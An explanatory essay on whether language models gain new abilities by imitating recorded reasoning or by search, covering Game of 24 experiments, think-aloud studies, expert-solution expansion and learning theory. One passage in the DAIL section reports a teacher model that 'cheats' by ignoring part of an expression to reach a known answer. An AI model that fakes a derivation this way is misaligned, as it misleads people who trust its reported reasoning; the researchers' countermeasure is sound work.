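# Imitating Human Reasoning or Searching: How AI Systems Come to Do New Things

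## Copying recorded thought and searching by trial: the basic ideas

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one small piece at a time. Developers can get such a program to solve problems in two broad ways. In imitation learning, they take a record of somebody solving problems and train the program to give high probability to what that demonstrator did or wrote. In search, a system produces many candidates, scores them and builds on the best, so it needs some way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Researchers disagree about whether copying can lead to ideas that nobody recorded, and about how much search adds to imitation.

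### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might get a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token.

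Training resembles a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a passage letter by letter and hears the right answer after each miss. The training program takes a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log p(actual next token, given the text so far)

The penalty (in natural logarithms) is about 0.82 if the passage continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". The program then adjusts the weights, the changeable numbers in the neural network, slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next token. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so whatever a model picks up from a conversation exists only in the text of that conversation and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, is lost when it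 ends.

The penalty in the formula depends only on how well the model predicts what the writer put down, whether or not it is true. This first stage of training is therefore imitation learning on an enormous scale, with the people who wrote the web's text as demonstrators. It still teaches a good deal, because a model cannot reliably continue "The square root of 4 is" without some understanding of square roots.

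Some of the text contains reasoning traces, in which a person or a model has written out the steps between a problem and its answer. Traces help a model because each token it writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, so it can use intermediate results in the steps that follow. But the name can mislead. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object that it implies a model's intermediate tokens resemble the steps a person might take. A trace also may not closely match the process that led to the answer.

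### Making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8

In the Game of 24 a player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to reach 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8 a finished answer is

(7 − 8÷8) × 4 = 24.

A learner that sees only this line can learn the form of an answer and a useful trick, that dividing a number by an equal number gives 1. The line doesn't show why anyone would think of dividing 8 by 8. Its order is also awkward for a program that writes from left to right, since the 7 comes before any of the arithmetic that justifies it. Such early commitments often ruin an attempt. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write out its steps on 100 fairly hard games. It solved 4% of them, and about 60% of its attempts could no longer succeed after the first step, that is, after three words such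 as "4 + 9".

A record of the hunt looks different:

> 8 × 4 = 32, leaving 7, 8, 32.
> 32 − 8 = 24, leaving 7, 24. That is the target, but the 7 is left over, so I go back to the start.
> 8 ÷ 8 = 1, leaving 1, 4, 7.
> 7 − 1 = 6, leaving 4, 6.
> 6 × 4 = 24, with nothing left over.

From this record, a learner can pick up the habit of tracking the leftover numbers, the test for being finished, and the practice of going back. It can also pick up the writer's misjudgments. This writer gave up on 8 × 4 too soon. Going back one step from the dead end would have left 7, 8 and 32, which give a second correct answer, since 7 × 8 = 56 and 56 − 32 = 24. A model trained on the record also copies the writer's decision to abandon 8 × 4.

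Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, measured how much a model gains from seeing dead ends in training. They used Countdown, a version of the game in which the target also varies, and wrote 12 simple search programs to generate 500,000 search records, only about 57% of which reached a solution. They trained one small model from scratch on these records and another on 500,000 clean solutions to the same problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems, against 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions, although it had seen far fewer correct answers. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a problem as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the output. This gave a model able to back up several tries where the other got one, though allowing several tries is the purpose of backing up. The model trained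 on searches still did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had copied.

Clean solutions can still help a model learn to search. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), a successor to *Stream of Search*, takes a model already trained on records of searches and gives it the first steps of a correct solution as a hint. The model then searches for the rest. In the running example, a model told only that 8 ÷ 8 = 1 has three numbers left to combine and far fewer ways to go wrong.

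The last way to tackle the puzzle uses no record at all. A short program picks two of the numbers, applies an operation, puts the result back and repeats until one number remains. Six pairs and four operations give 24 possible first moves, followed by 12 possible second moves and 4 possible third moves, which makes 1,152 complete sequences (more if the program tries subtraction and division both ways round). A second piece of code, called a verifier, checks whether the last number is 24. In general, a verifier is a procedure that tells whether a candidate is right, or how good it is. The program will find both (7 − 8÷8) × 4 and 8×7 − 8×4 without being shown either. It has no memory, so it starts from scratch when given four new numbers, and a learner benefits only if somebody trains it on the results.

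Trying every possibility works for four small numbers but not for a long proof, which has too many possible lines. Yao and colleagues therefore used a language model to guide the search. GPT-4 proposed next equations, rated each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best five at each of three steps. Its success rate rose from 4% to 74% without any change to its weights. Repeated attempts without this search helped less. When the researchers drew 100 ordinary step-by-step attempts per game and counted the game as solved if any of them was right (a measure called pass@k, here with k = 100), the success rate was 49%.

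### Where the training signal comes from

When a model learns by imitation, the training program shifts it toward the demonstrator's choice at every token. The Gureckis Lab, in its course notes on reinforcement learning (RL), calls this corrective feedback because it specifies what the learner should have done. RL instead uses evaluative feedback, which scores what the learner did without indicating what would have been better. Scores are useful in practice, according to the notes, because specific corrections are often hard to get.

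For the 24 puzzle, RL might go like this. The model writes 64 attempts. The verifier gives 1 to each attempt that legally reaches 24 and 0 to the others. The training program makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely, and the model writes another 64. Suppose one attempt is 8×7 − 8×4, while the recorded solution is (7 − 8÷8) × 4. Imitation training on the recorded solution makes the alternative less likely, even though it is also correct, while RL rewards both equally. But if all 64 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from this simple kind of RL, whereas it could have learned something by imitating a single worked solution.

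Gandhi and colleagues also tried the two methods in sequence. They had the model that had learned from search records attempt problems, trained it on the successful attempts, and repeated the cycle. Three rounds raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and another reinforcement learning method raised it by about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a set of training problems left unsolved in the original search records, but only about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 programs used to produce those records could solve.

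In programming, evolution also uses a score, but it keeps a population of candidates instead of adjusting the probabilities in one model. The program makes random changes to the candidates, selects the best results and breeds the next generation from them. Keeping a population matters because a score can mislead. If candidates are scored by their closeness to 24, 7 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 27 looks promising, but changing any single plus sign makes it worse, so a program that followed only its best candidate would get stuck there. Evolution, RL and the tree search of Yao and colleagues are all forms of search, and all depend on the quality of the scoring.

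### Senses of "new"

Whether any of this yields something new depends on what "new" means. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls P-creative (for "psychological"), from ideas that nobody is known to have had before, which she calls H-creative (for "historical"). Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still had to think of it herself. Similarly, when a model solves an unfamiliar hand in the Game of 24, the solution is new to the model but not to humanity, since websites list the solvable hands.

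Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how a new idea relates to existing ones. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist likens the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something that an existing style of thought already allowed but nobody had noticed, which Boden compares to turning off the motorway onto a small road. Transformational creativity changes the rules of a style of thought, so that people can have ideas that were unthinkable under the old rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that startled professional players in 2016, as exploratory, and relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational.

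*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns the scheme into three operations that a program could carry out: take structure from a new source, change the candidate while keeping the rules, or change the rules that decide which candidates count. The number game shows why changing the rules is the hard case for search. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division cannot turn 1, 1, 1 and 1 into 24, but if the factorial is allowed, (1+1+1+1)! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A verifier written for the original game would reject that answer, so a system trained against it would learn to avoid adding the factorial. A person or some other system has to judge whether the new rule is worth having.

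Boden described a similar difficulty. She wrote that a computer could produce novel combinations forever, and that even programs that transform their own rules are fairly easy to build. The hard part was giving a computer a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to judge which results have any value. Training on trillions of tokens has gone a long way toward supplying the knowledge. How to judge the results is less settled, except in fields such as mathematics where a verifier can do it.

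*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that her categories centred on a human creator, and that academics now use them to classify AI output as "sophisticated search" and hence as "not really creative". This is a fair objection to using the categories to decide in advance whether AI output is creative. It is a weaker objection to applying them to results, because people can investigate whether an idea was already on record, and whether it needed a new concept, without first deciding what sort of mind produced it. Here, "new insight" will mean a true or useful idea that was not in the training data and does not follow from it by routine steps. Such an idea must be more than new to the model, but it need not change any rules.

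### The dispute

One camp holds that copying gives only a crude approximation of human thinking. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (RL), told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models are about "mimicking people". They learn what a person did in a situation, not what happens when they act themselves, and Sutton expects discovery to come from trying things. The other camp holds that copying gives a system the ability to think further. In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that RL would almost never find anything to reward without imitation as a starting point, and that no one could have trained a model to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by RL from scratch. The two still disagree about whether human text is a good place to begin, but each accepts part of the other's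 view. Patel thinks a method that needs no human data will probably win in the end, and Sutton, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Developers of leading systems use both methods, so these systems do not offer a clean test of either. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages in the training of current models. The first two, pretraining on general text and instruction tuning on worked responses, are imitation. Preference alignment then uses people's or models' rankings of rival answers, and the last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The finished model may search again when someone uses it, by writing a long trace with many false starts or by making many attempts in parallel. When such a system produces a new proof, the decisive idea may therefore come mainly from the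 text it learned to imitate, the attempts a verifier rewarded in training, or the search it ran while working on the proof. Finding out what each contributed requires experiments that vary one and hold the others fixed.

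## What records of human reasoning contain and leave out

Imitation learning starts from what people have recorded, and they record little of how they think. The one-line answer to a Game of 24 puzzle, for example, leaves out most of the thinking behind it. Researchers have tried to get fuller records by asking people to talk or write as they think, and more recently by using language models to predict the missing parts.

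### Finished solutions and proofs

A textbook solution gives the steps that establish a result, in an order that suits the reader. It usually skips steps that a trained reader can supply. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, call these omissions didactic shortcuts. An author might write "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and give only the roots. One geometry solution in their data relies on an angle being acute without showing that it is. Finished solutions also leave out the author's dead ends and the mistakes the author caught and went back to fix.

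The order of steps in a written solution can also mislead. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually write up a solution after they have found it, so conclusions often come before the steps that support them. Someone might find that angles A and B of a triangle are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then see that the triangle is equilateral, but the written solution may state this in its first line. A model that writes from left to right would then have to state the conclusion before working out the steps, just as it has to write the 7 in (7 − 8÷8) × 4 = 24 before working out the rest of the equation.

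The author's choice of approach does survive in a finished solution, though without the reasons for it or the alternatives that the author rejected.

### Thinking aloud

In think-aloud studies, psychologists ask people to speak while they work, so the recording begins before the speaker knows how the attempt will end. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) analysed nearly 5,000 spoken attempts at the Game of 24, probably the largest experiment of this kind. Language models turned each transcript into a search graph, a diagram of the positions a player considered and the moves between them. They did this almost as reliably as human coders. Speech therefore records false starts and returns to earlier positions clearly enough for a program to map them, but it records less of the player's judgement. A player who says "eight times four, no" reports a move and its rejection without saying why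 the position looked hopeless, and may not be able to explain why.

Recorded speech is also short and often wrong. For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote 30 problems that need no specialist knowledge and collected 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 people. The median transcript was 326 words long. Of the transcripts, 507 reached a correct answer and 836 reached a wrong one. A developer training on this material would have to either include a lot of failed reasoning or keep only about 500 short examples.

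### Paying for thoughts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, tried to buy a record of thinking on a much larger scale. Its Visible Thoughts Project asked writers to play the dungeon master in a text adventure and write down their thoughts before each passage of story. The thoughts had to help produce the passage rather than explain it afterwards.

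In MIRI's sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout on the way to breakfast. According to the notes, the shout came from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just met a zombie, and the student's roommate Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the story, Lior then hopes aloud that Morven won't set the academy on fire. The story text contains no hint of a zombie at that point, so a model trained on the text alone would have to guess the plan behind it.

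Writers marked their notes by type. Some notes described events in the fictional world, some dealt with the craft of the story, such as where the tension lay or what the player was probably wondering, and some listed facts to remember for later. MIRI also suggested that writers add a note when they got stuck and had to back up and rethink. These notes were optional, so even records meant to capture a writer's thinking could leave out the false starts.

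Each step required about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story. A full run of 1,000 steps came to some 300,000 words, or two months of a skilled author's time. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a further hundred, which it expected to take about 20 author-years. It mainly wanted to make models easier to understand, though it thought they might also become more capable. MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. The data set was unfinished, nobody had come forward to build an organisation around it, and the field had moved on. The failure is much stronger evidence about cost and management than about whether a model could have learned from the notes.

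### Solutions written for a model to copy

A cheaper approach is to ask people to write out their reasoning on ordinary problems. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) lists the drawbacks: the work is expensive and hard to scale, its quality depends on the annotators, and the text is unlike what the model would write itself. The approach also offers no clear way to solve problems too hard for the annotators, which is a serious limit for anyone hoping to get new insight from imitation alone.

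Du and colleagues compared human and machine reasoning traces on the same 50 competition problems. The machine traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, which writes a long exploratory trace before it answers. The human traces came from volunteers who had competed in mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each set, which continued its imitation learning on a small collection of examples, and tested it on 256 problems from two American contests. Fine-tuning on 20 of QwQ's traces brought the base model's accuracy on a single attempt to 17.10%, compared with 11.72% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice as large.

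The volunteers produced four versions of their solutions, none of which helped. In the first, they described their thinking in great detail and were told not to copy the style of reasoning models. In the second, they added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles. In the third, they tried simple special cases first, and in the fourth, they put the steps in the order a solver might have discovered them.

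| Fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Correct on one attempt | Correct by majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| QwQ traces with wrong final answers | 50 | 21.21% | 33.59% |
| Solutions from an ordinary model, five variants | 2,499–4,953 | 11.10–12.36% | 14.45–15.75% |
| Human solutions, four versions | 50 | 3.88–5.51% | 10.94–15.23% |
| Human solutions edited by a model, two variants | 50 | 7.82–10.03% | 15.62–17.97% |
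| None (20 QwQ traces shown in the prompt) | – | 5.38% | 13.28% |

Du and colleagues suspect that differences in style partly explain the weaker results of models trained on human solutions. Several people wrote those solutions in different styles, and 50 examples may be too few for a model to learn what they share. The majority-voting results are consistent with this. On single attempts, models trained on human solutions did much worse than those trained on an ordinary model's solutions, but they came close when the most common answer from several attempts was used. Both stayed far below the models trained on QwQ's traces. Differences in style can't fully explain the gap, however, because the ordinary model wrote consistently and supplied up to a hundred times as many examples, yet the model trained on them still fell far short of QwQ's results.

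The experiments rule out some simpler explanations. QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than the human solutions, still gave 19.67%, so length does not explain the result. Removing phrases such as "but wait" made little difference (18.70%), and traces that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones. Du and colleagues conclude that the structure of the traces matters, but they do not identify which part of it. The same traces did not help the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the student, so they seem to have drawn on abilities that the larger version already had.

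Two other differences could explain some of the gap. QwQ and the student both come from the Qwen team, so QwQ's traces may have been close to text that the student was already likely to produce. QwQ also wrote its traces while solving the problems, whereas the volunteers composed or rearranged theirs when they already knew the answer. Even the fourth version presents a plausible order of discovery, which may not be the order in which anyone actually found the solution. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a model could learn from a live recording of expert thought. Du and colleagues remain optimistic about carefully curated human traces.

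### Expanding what experts wrote

Mendes and colleagues took the expert's solution as it was and had the model fill it out. They argue that expert solutions are out of distribution for a model that has already learned to reason in its own way. Such a model works in small steps, and a reasoning model also checks its work and changes course. Fine-tuning on terse human solutions teaches it to skip work it needs to do. In their tests, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to copy the expert solutions directly made it much better at the problems it had trained on, but worse at new ones than it was before the fine-tuning.

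Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) begins with a frozen copy of the model being trained, called the teacher, which sees the problem together with an expert's solution. The teacher is instructed to solve the problem as if for the first time, deriving every result and never mentioning the expert's solution. The resulting expanded solutions are about four times as long as the expert's.

Reasoning models did this badly. They kept referring to the solution they had seen, and because they had it, they corrected themselves less often. For these models, the student, which hasn't seen the solution, proposes each token. The teacher accepts the token if the teacher assigns it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise chooses another. The trace therefore keeps much of the student's style while following the expert's argument.

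A teacher that knows where it must arrive can also cheat. In one trace it simply ignored the irrational part of an expression in order to reach the right answer. To discourage the student from learning such tricks, Mendes and colleagues set up another frozen copy that sees only a list of intermediate results taken from the expert's solution, without the reasoning between them. This copy, the negative reference, tends to jump from one result to the next. Training then minimises, summed over the tokens of each trace,

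loss = D(student, teacher) − 0.1 × D(student, negative reference),

where D measures how far apart two models' next-token probabilities are. The student moves toward the teacher and slightly away from the copy that jumps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on 417 old problems from the AIME, a contest for strong American school students. They picked problems that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and used solutions that enthusiasts had posted online.

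| Benchmark | One attempt, before | One attempt, after DAIL | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The gains appear only when the model has many tries. It can reach more solutions but is no more reliable, which is useful mainly when there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. Most of the improvement seems to come from the expansion. On BeyondAIME, imitating the teacher without the negative term gave 44%, and adding that term solved only two more of the benchmark's 100 problems.

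One comparison shows that the expert's written solutions mattered. When the model was given only the final answer and had to invent a justification, training on those justifications lowered its performance. The expert's solutions must have contained something the model could not make up from the answer, presumably the method.

Mendes and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models matched their earlier performance with roughly half as many tokens. The training traces stopped after 256 tokens, so the models could learn only from the opening of each argument, where an approach is chosen. Weaker models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 24% on BeyondAIME with 128 attempts and fell from 0.64% to 0.47% with one attempt.

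### Inferring the thoughts behind ordinary text

DAIL needs expert solutions, which are scarce. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to web pages. They treated each text as a compressed result of longer thinking and tried to reconstruct that thinking. They split each document into chunks of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the background knowledge and reasoning that could lead from the preceding text to each chunk. If a statistics page includes only the instruction to centre the data first, for example, the inserted thought explains how uncentred data would distort the result.

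The student then trains on the thoughts and text together. Half the time, at random, the thought comes before its chunk of text, which teaches the student to think before writing. Otherwise it comes after, which teaches the student to infer a thought from text. Once the student can infer thoughts, it can replace GPT-4o-mini and generate them for its own further training.

To choose among its own thoughts, the model draws four candidates for each chunk and gives each a weight:

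weight = p(thought) × p(text | thought) ÷ q(thought | text)

Here p(thought) is the probability of the thought before the model is given the chunk, p(text | thought) is the probability of the chunk given the thought, and q(thought | text) is the probability of producing the thought given the chunk. All three are also conditioned on the preceding text. The program then picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

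Some invented numbers show the effect. A thought that just reveals the next sentence might make the text very likely (0.9), but the model would rarely generate it before seeing the text (0.001) and would generate it much more often with the text in view (0.3). Its weight is 0.9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.3 = 0.003. A genuine step toward the sentence might have values of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.05, for a weight of 0.04. The program is about 13 times as likely to keep the genuine step.

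Ruan and colleagues tested the approach on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 480 million tokens of mathematical web text and a fixed training budget of 8 billion tokens. When trained on the text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts added, TinyLlama solved 25.38% of MATH, a set of competition problems. It solved 5.74% when trained on the raw text repeated, and 11.18% when trained on 8 billion tokens of fresh text. Training on pages rewritten with reasoning mixed in gave 19.36%, so a large part of the gain came from having GPT-4o-mini write out reasoning in any form. GPT-4o-mini is far stronger than TinyLlama, so this is partly distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output.

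The experiments with self-written thoughts partly answer that objection. The researchers first trained the model on 240 million tokens with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini. The model then wrote its own thoughts for a larger collection, and the researchers retrained it on the results. Its accuracy on MATH rose over three such rounds and exceeded that of a model trained on the raw text. Generating more candidate thoughts for each chunk of text also helped. As a side effect, the model got worse over the rounds at solving simple word problems from a few examples, possibly because so much mathematical text had weakened its grasp of ordinary language.

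Later work extends the idea beyond mathematics. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) had models simulate the thinking behind expert texts in science and law. Training on the legal material improved results on science and engineering questions by 4.3 points, which hints that some of what the model learned was not specific to law.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, inserted inferred reasoning into general web pages and measured how well a small model trained on them predicted ordinary web text. With 32 insertions per page, the model did as well as if it had had 1.80 times as much real data. Simple paraphrases gave a factor of 1.48, and joining each page's paraphrases into one long document, with no inferred reasoning, gave 1.64. About half of the advantage over simple paraphrases may therefore have nothing to do with the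 reasoning. An outside model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote all the added text, and Kim and colleagues worried more about distillation with the reasoning than with the paraphrases.

### Whether an inferred thought is a record

Nobody observed an inferred thought and the writer never confirmed it, so it is not a record in the historical sense. Ruan and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini's thoughts a "proxy" for the human ones. Their weight measures how well a thought accounts for a text, but different thoughts can account for the same text. For example, one player may reach (7 − 8÷8) × 4 by noticing that 8 ÷ 8 makes 1, while another may work backward from 6 × 4 and look for a way to make 6. A model also can't recover a false start that left no mark on the text, though it can invent one.

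Some of the prompts show plainly that the reasoning is invented. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) works backward from a finished piece of writing, and its prompt forbids past tenses so that the reasoning reads as if it came before the writing. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) does much the same for software, giving the model the finished code but telling it never to mention that code. If the code uses a HashMap (a kind of lookup table), the model is supposed to write that it thinks a HashMap would be best.

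Human accounts have some of the same weakness, as the volunteers' rearranged solutions show. But a volunteer can remember part of what happened, while a model has only the text and what it has learned from other writing. An inferred thought is better described as a hypothesis about how a competent writer could have arrived at the text. Researchers could test such inferences directly with the spoken attempts at the Game of 24, by having a model infer the thoughts behind a player's final equation and comparing them with what the player said.

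The hypothesis may not need to be true to be useful for training, because a derivation that makes the next line follow is worth learning whether or not the author went through it. Its truth does matter for deciding what imitation can achieve, because a model trained on inferred thoughts is copying another model's output, or its own, selected for its fit to human text. Drawing four candidates, scoring them and keeping one is a small search that uses the human text as the verifier. The gains that Ruan and colleagues got from self-written thoughts therefore come partly from search.

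## What a model learns by copying reasoning traces

Whoever wrote a trace, and whether or not it matches anyone's real thinking, the training program treats it in the same way. It adjusts the weights to maximise

the sum, over every token t of every trace, of log p(token t | the problem and the tokens before t).

This is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed, applied to a chosen set of traces. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a higher sum means the model is more likely to write the whole trace. If a model gives the tokens of a three-token trace probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it would reproduce that trace 36% of the time. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, never its own, so it gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes.

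### Why intermediate steps help

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows what a learner gains from seeing the steps. In its setting, a fixed rule reads a string, adds one token to the end and repeats this T times. The last token is the answer. One learner trains on the complete strings and another only on the starting strings and answers. Both must predict the answers for new starting strings.

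Suppose the rule gives each of the last ten bits a weight, writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and runs for 100 steps. A complete string then holds 100 worked examples of the same rule. The learner only has to find weights that fit all of them, and a standard method called linear programming does that quickly. A learner with only the answer must also work out the 99 bits in between, each of which affects later ones. Joshi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this efficiently as such rules grow, assuming certain simple circuits are hard to learn. That assumption holds if, for example, RSA encryption is hard to break.

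Seeing the steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In the worst case that number grows in proportion to

- d × T when the learner sees only answers, and
- d × log T when it sees complete traces,

where d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the family of possible rules is. For a trace of 1,000 steps, T is 1,000 and log T is about 7. Some families of rules really do need the larger number. For the weighted-sum rules above, Joshi and colleagues could not tell whether the gap in examples is real, so the proven advantage there is in computing time.

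They also constructed a family of rules that can imitate any computer program. A learner that sees every step can learn such a program efficiently, and the number of examples it needs depends mainly on the program's length and hardly at all on how long the program runs. In principle, copying can therefore teach any procedure that somebody can carry out in full on paper. The proof requires the same rule to apply at every step, as it does in a language model, because the model's weights don't change from token to token. The proof also requires complete traces that follow the rule exactly, but human solutions skip steps. Somebody must also already have the procedure. The learner can get new answers by applying it to new inputs, but the theory gives no reason to expect the learner to find a new procedure.

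### Small errors in long traces

Joshi and colleagues graded only the final answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses the same framework but applies a stricter test, in which one wrong token makes the whole output wrong. Longer outputs seem more likely to fail under this test. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

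The damage can be worse than this if one error leads to others. A trace with a slip in its third line is out of distribution for a model that has trained only on correct third lines, so its next lines may be worse. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate a bound that the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose that a task has H steps, each worth up to one point, and that the copy errs at a rate ε in positions the expert would reach. Then

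expected loss compared with the expert ≤ roughly ε × H².

One factor of H comes from the chance of making a mistake somewhere, which is about εH, and the other from the points lost after a mistake, which can be as many as H. With ε = 0.001, the copy could lose about 10 points out of 100 over 100 steps, and 40 out of 200 over 200 steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss is this large for some tasks.

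Foster and colleagues proved a much milder bound for the objective that language models use. With n expert traces and a finite set of candidate rules, the copy's expected loss is, with high probability, at most about

8 × R × log(number of candidate rules) ÷ n,

where R is the most that a whole attempt can earn. (The exact formula has a further term for the desired level of confidence.) H does not appear. If only the final answer earns a point, R is 1 and longer traces cost nothing extra. If every step earns a point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to length instead of its square.

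This is because a candidate rule that departs from the expert somewhere in one trace out of ten will almost certainly contradict at least one of several hundred training traces, however long they are. Training therefore limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a trace, so the error per step must be lower when traces are longer. The 37% calculation instead holds the error per step fixed at 1%.

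The bound holds when the candidate rules include the expert's own, the model uses the same weights at every step, and the expert always does the same thing in the same position. Human writers don't meet the last condition, because two people, or one person on two days, will continue the same argument differently. Foster and colleagues proved a weaker bound for experts who vary in this way. When only the final answer counts, longer traces still don't increase the loss, but the loss shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many traces instead of twice as many. When every step earns points, the number of traces needed can again grow with the square of the length. In their experiments, models trained to copy a simulated walking robot and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. Simpler tests on generated text gave a similar but less clear result.

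Real models can also get worse as a trace goes on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested reasoning models on permutation puzzles that a simple search program solves in under a tenth of a second. GPT-4o, by then an old model, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.5% per step. At that constant rate it would have solved 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50, but it solved 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. The paper attributes this to the model losing track of the puzzle's state as the text grows longer. Assuming a constant 1% error rate can therefore be too optimistic for some tasks.

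### Learning to go back

In all these calculations a mistake is final, but a solver can notice one and return to an earlier position. For some problems, the chance of a correct attempt falls exponentially with the number of steps. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves that a model can solve such problems with a number of successive attempts that grows only polynomially, if its reflections reliably pick out early errors. For example, suppose a model picks the right step half the time and a problem has 20 steps. It would need about a million attempts on average if it started from scratch after each failure, but only about 40 step choices if it could recognise each wrong step immediately.

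Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on search records that included many examples of going back to an earlier position. The model made about two arithmetic errors per search on average and still solved half of its new number puzzles, so many of its errors evidently didn't prevent it from finding a solution. It also didn't simply adopt the habits of one of the 12 programs it had copied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the positions it visited and those the programs visited ranged from 0.27 to 0.57. The programs relied on outside code to compute the result of each move, whereas the model had to work out the results itself.

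*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* gives a model correct steps as hints but keeps the failures that come before them. The method takes one of the model's own failed searches, finds where the search missed a step on the correct path, and inserts that step. It then removes everything after that point and has the model continue from there. The result resembles what the model might have written itself, which keeps the training text close to the positions the model actually reaches. A record of a perfect solution would not help the model in those positions.

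Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, argue that ordinary copying of traces will fail on hard problems for three reasons. The model drifts away from the positions it saw in training, the traces contain no search for it to learn, and the computation needed to find an answer by repeated attempts grows exponentially. They also criticize existing forms of reinforcement learning and tree search. They propose a "Diligent Learner", which follows one line of reasoning at a time, uses a validator (a kind of verifier) to check it, and backs up after a failure. They prove that it can learn efficiently from traces under two assumptions that they call mild and realistic.

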